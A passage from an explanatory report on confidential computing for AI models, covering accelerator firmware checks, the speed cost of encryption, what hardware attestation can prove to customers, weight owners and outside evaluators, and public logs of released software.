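Thiergart and colleagues' example of the first approach is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of operations. If an answer should consist of loading a prompt, running the layers in order and returning a token, an extra copying step breaks the sequence. The accelerator also controls access to its own memory, which removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. But this approach needs new chips, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware features take years to develop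 and that laboratories can't influence a vendor's plans after the fact. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

A laboratory can fuse operations into larger programs without the chip maker's help, but this makes the software more complicated. The host then cannot insert a step between the fused operations, although the laboratory must still check that no series of the larger programs leaks anything. Either remedy would suit answering prompts better than interpretability research, because answering prompts follows much the same steps each time, while a researcher may want a different sequence every day.

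### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a model down mainly when data moves between the processor and the accelerator, because the chips must encrypt it. *πCreds* concludes that many language-model workloads therefore lose little speed. In a 2024 benchmark on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a loss below 7 per cent for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Some of the researchers worked for Phala, which sells this kind of service, so an independent measurement would be useful.

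The pattern makes sense, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens is only about four kilobytes, while answering it takes billions of calculations inside the accelerator. Loading the model moves far more data. If encryption cut the transfer rate from 50 to 5 gigabytes a second, a 1.05-terabyte model would take three and a half minutes to load instead of 21 seconds. That hardly matters for a model that stays loaded all week, but it would noticeably slow a service that swaps between models every few minutes. The benchmark covered answering prompts, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its results don't necessarily apply to training a much larger model across thousands of chips, because the chips exchange data at every step.

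### Four parties who want proof

Whether a given attestation is useful depends on who is asking and what they want to know.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What attestation can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | Can the provider's staff read my documents? | That an approved program receives them | Whether that program stores or leaks them |
| A weight owner on a rented server | Can the host copy my weights? | That only my program gets the key | Physical attacks by the host |
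| An outside evaluator | Is the model on sale the one I tested? | That the service loaded the same weight file and filters | Whether some users get a different service |
| The public | Does everyone get the software that the company published? | Nothing, unless the company publishes its measurements | Whether the software is any good |

Cloud companies already offer the hardware for the weight owner's case. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, dates NVIDIA's first confidential accelerator to 2023 and Google's confidential cloud machines with that chip to May 2025. A customer who rents such a machine can check its attestation herself, but her users can check it only if she gives them the report and tells them which measurement to expect.

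Confidential computing doesn't help a weight owner once a usable copy has left the protected hardware. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, suggest keeping a small set of influential weights only in the protected hardware, as a key. In a test with 100 kinds of image, a model without its key was 1.02 per cent accurate, about the same as guessing. They tested image and text models far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and the scheme doesn't protect against attackers who break the hardware that holds the key.

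Anthropic has published design principles for confidential inference, which answers prompts inside protected hardware. Its white paper considers using accelerators with built-in protection, or connecting accelerators without it to a protected area in the main processor. The second option would let a developer use more kinds of chip, but it enlarges the trusted computing base. Customers cannot verify that a running service follows the design until it returns attestations that match the design.

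Consumer services have gone further. According to Wang and colleagues, Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models in protected environments on Google's own accelerators, and the user's device checks an attestation before it connects. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too large for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. Apple leaves out the remote login that administrators normally use for repairs, and outside researchers can inspect the software images.

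Google and Apple design the chips, run the servers and write the software that checks the attestation. Their systems therefore protect users much better against a rogue employee than against a decision by the company itself. The check is more independent when the chip maker, the cloud company and the AI developer are different firms, because all three would have to cooperate to deceive the customer. But if only one chip maker is involved, a flaw in its chips can still undo the protection.

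An outside evaluator needs to know that the model she tested in March is still the one answering customers in June. If the developer includes a fingerprint of the weight file in the measurement, she can compare the two models without seeing the weights. The measurement should also cover any adapters, the filters and the system prompt, since each can change the model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies the same idea to a funding body that uses AI to assess applications and wants outsiders to be able to audit the process. Attestation can't show that the evaluator's test was sound, and a developer could still run a second service without attestation for selected customers.

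### Public logs of released software

A measurement is a long number, and a user who receives one has no idea whether it belongs to a good program. If the provider alone tells her which numbers to accept, it can give her the number of a special version that records her conversations. A public log prevents the provider from doing this secretly:

1. The developer adds the measurement of every version it releases to a list that anyone can read and nobody can shorten.
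2. The user's device asks the server for an attestation, and for proof that the measurement in it is on the list.
3. If the proof is missing, the device sends nothing.

The device can check an entry without downloading the whole list. The log arranges its entries in a tree, where each fingerprint covers the two below it and the top one covers everything. To check one entry among a million, the device needs about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. It uses them to recalculate the top fingerprint and compares the result with the published one.

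The developer could still show one list to the user and another to everybody else. To prevent this, independent organisations can keep and sign their own copies of the top fingerprint, much as the auditor in the previous section held fingerprints of the access log. The device then requires their signatures. Apple keeps such a log for Private Cloud Compute, and Meta has an outside company record the software behind WhatsApp's private AI processing.

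A log keeps a permanent record of each software release, but it can't stop a developer from releasing harmful software to everyone, and the record helps only if somebody examines it. The most useful releases include the source code and exact build instructions, so that anyone can compile the program and get the same measurement. AI developers may not want to publish the software that runs their best models, because it reveals how they make the models fast. They could publish only the small part that receives users' data and decides where it may go, and run the rest in a separate protected machine that can't store or send out anything except the answer.

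Even then, the log has to cover that second machine's measurement, or the developer could replace the machine with one that keeps copies. Thiergart and colleagues ask for something similar inside the laboratory. Each accelerator would keep proving which code it runs, and a tamper-evident log would record the results. An outside auditor could check that log for unapproved code without seeing the weights.
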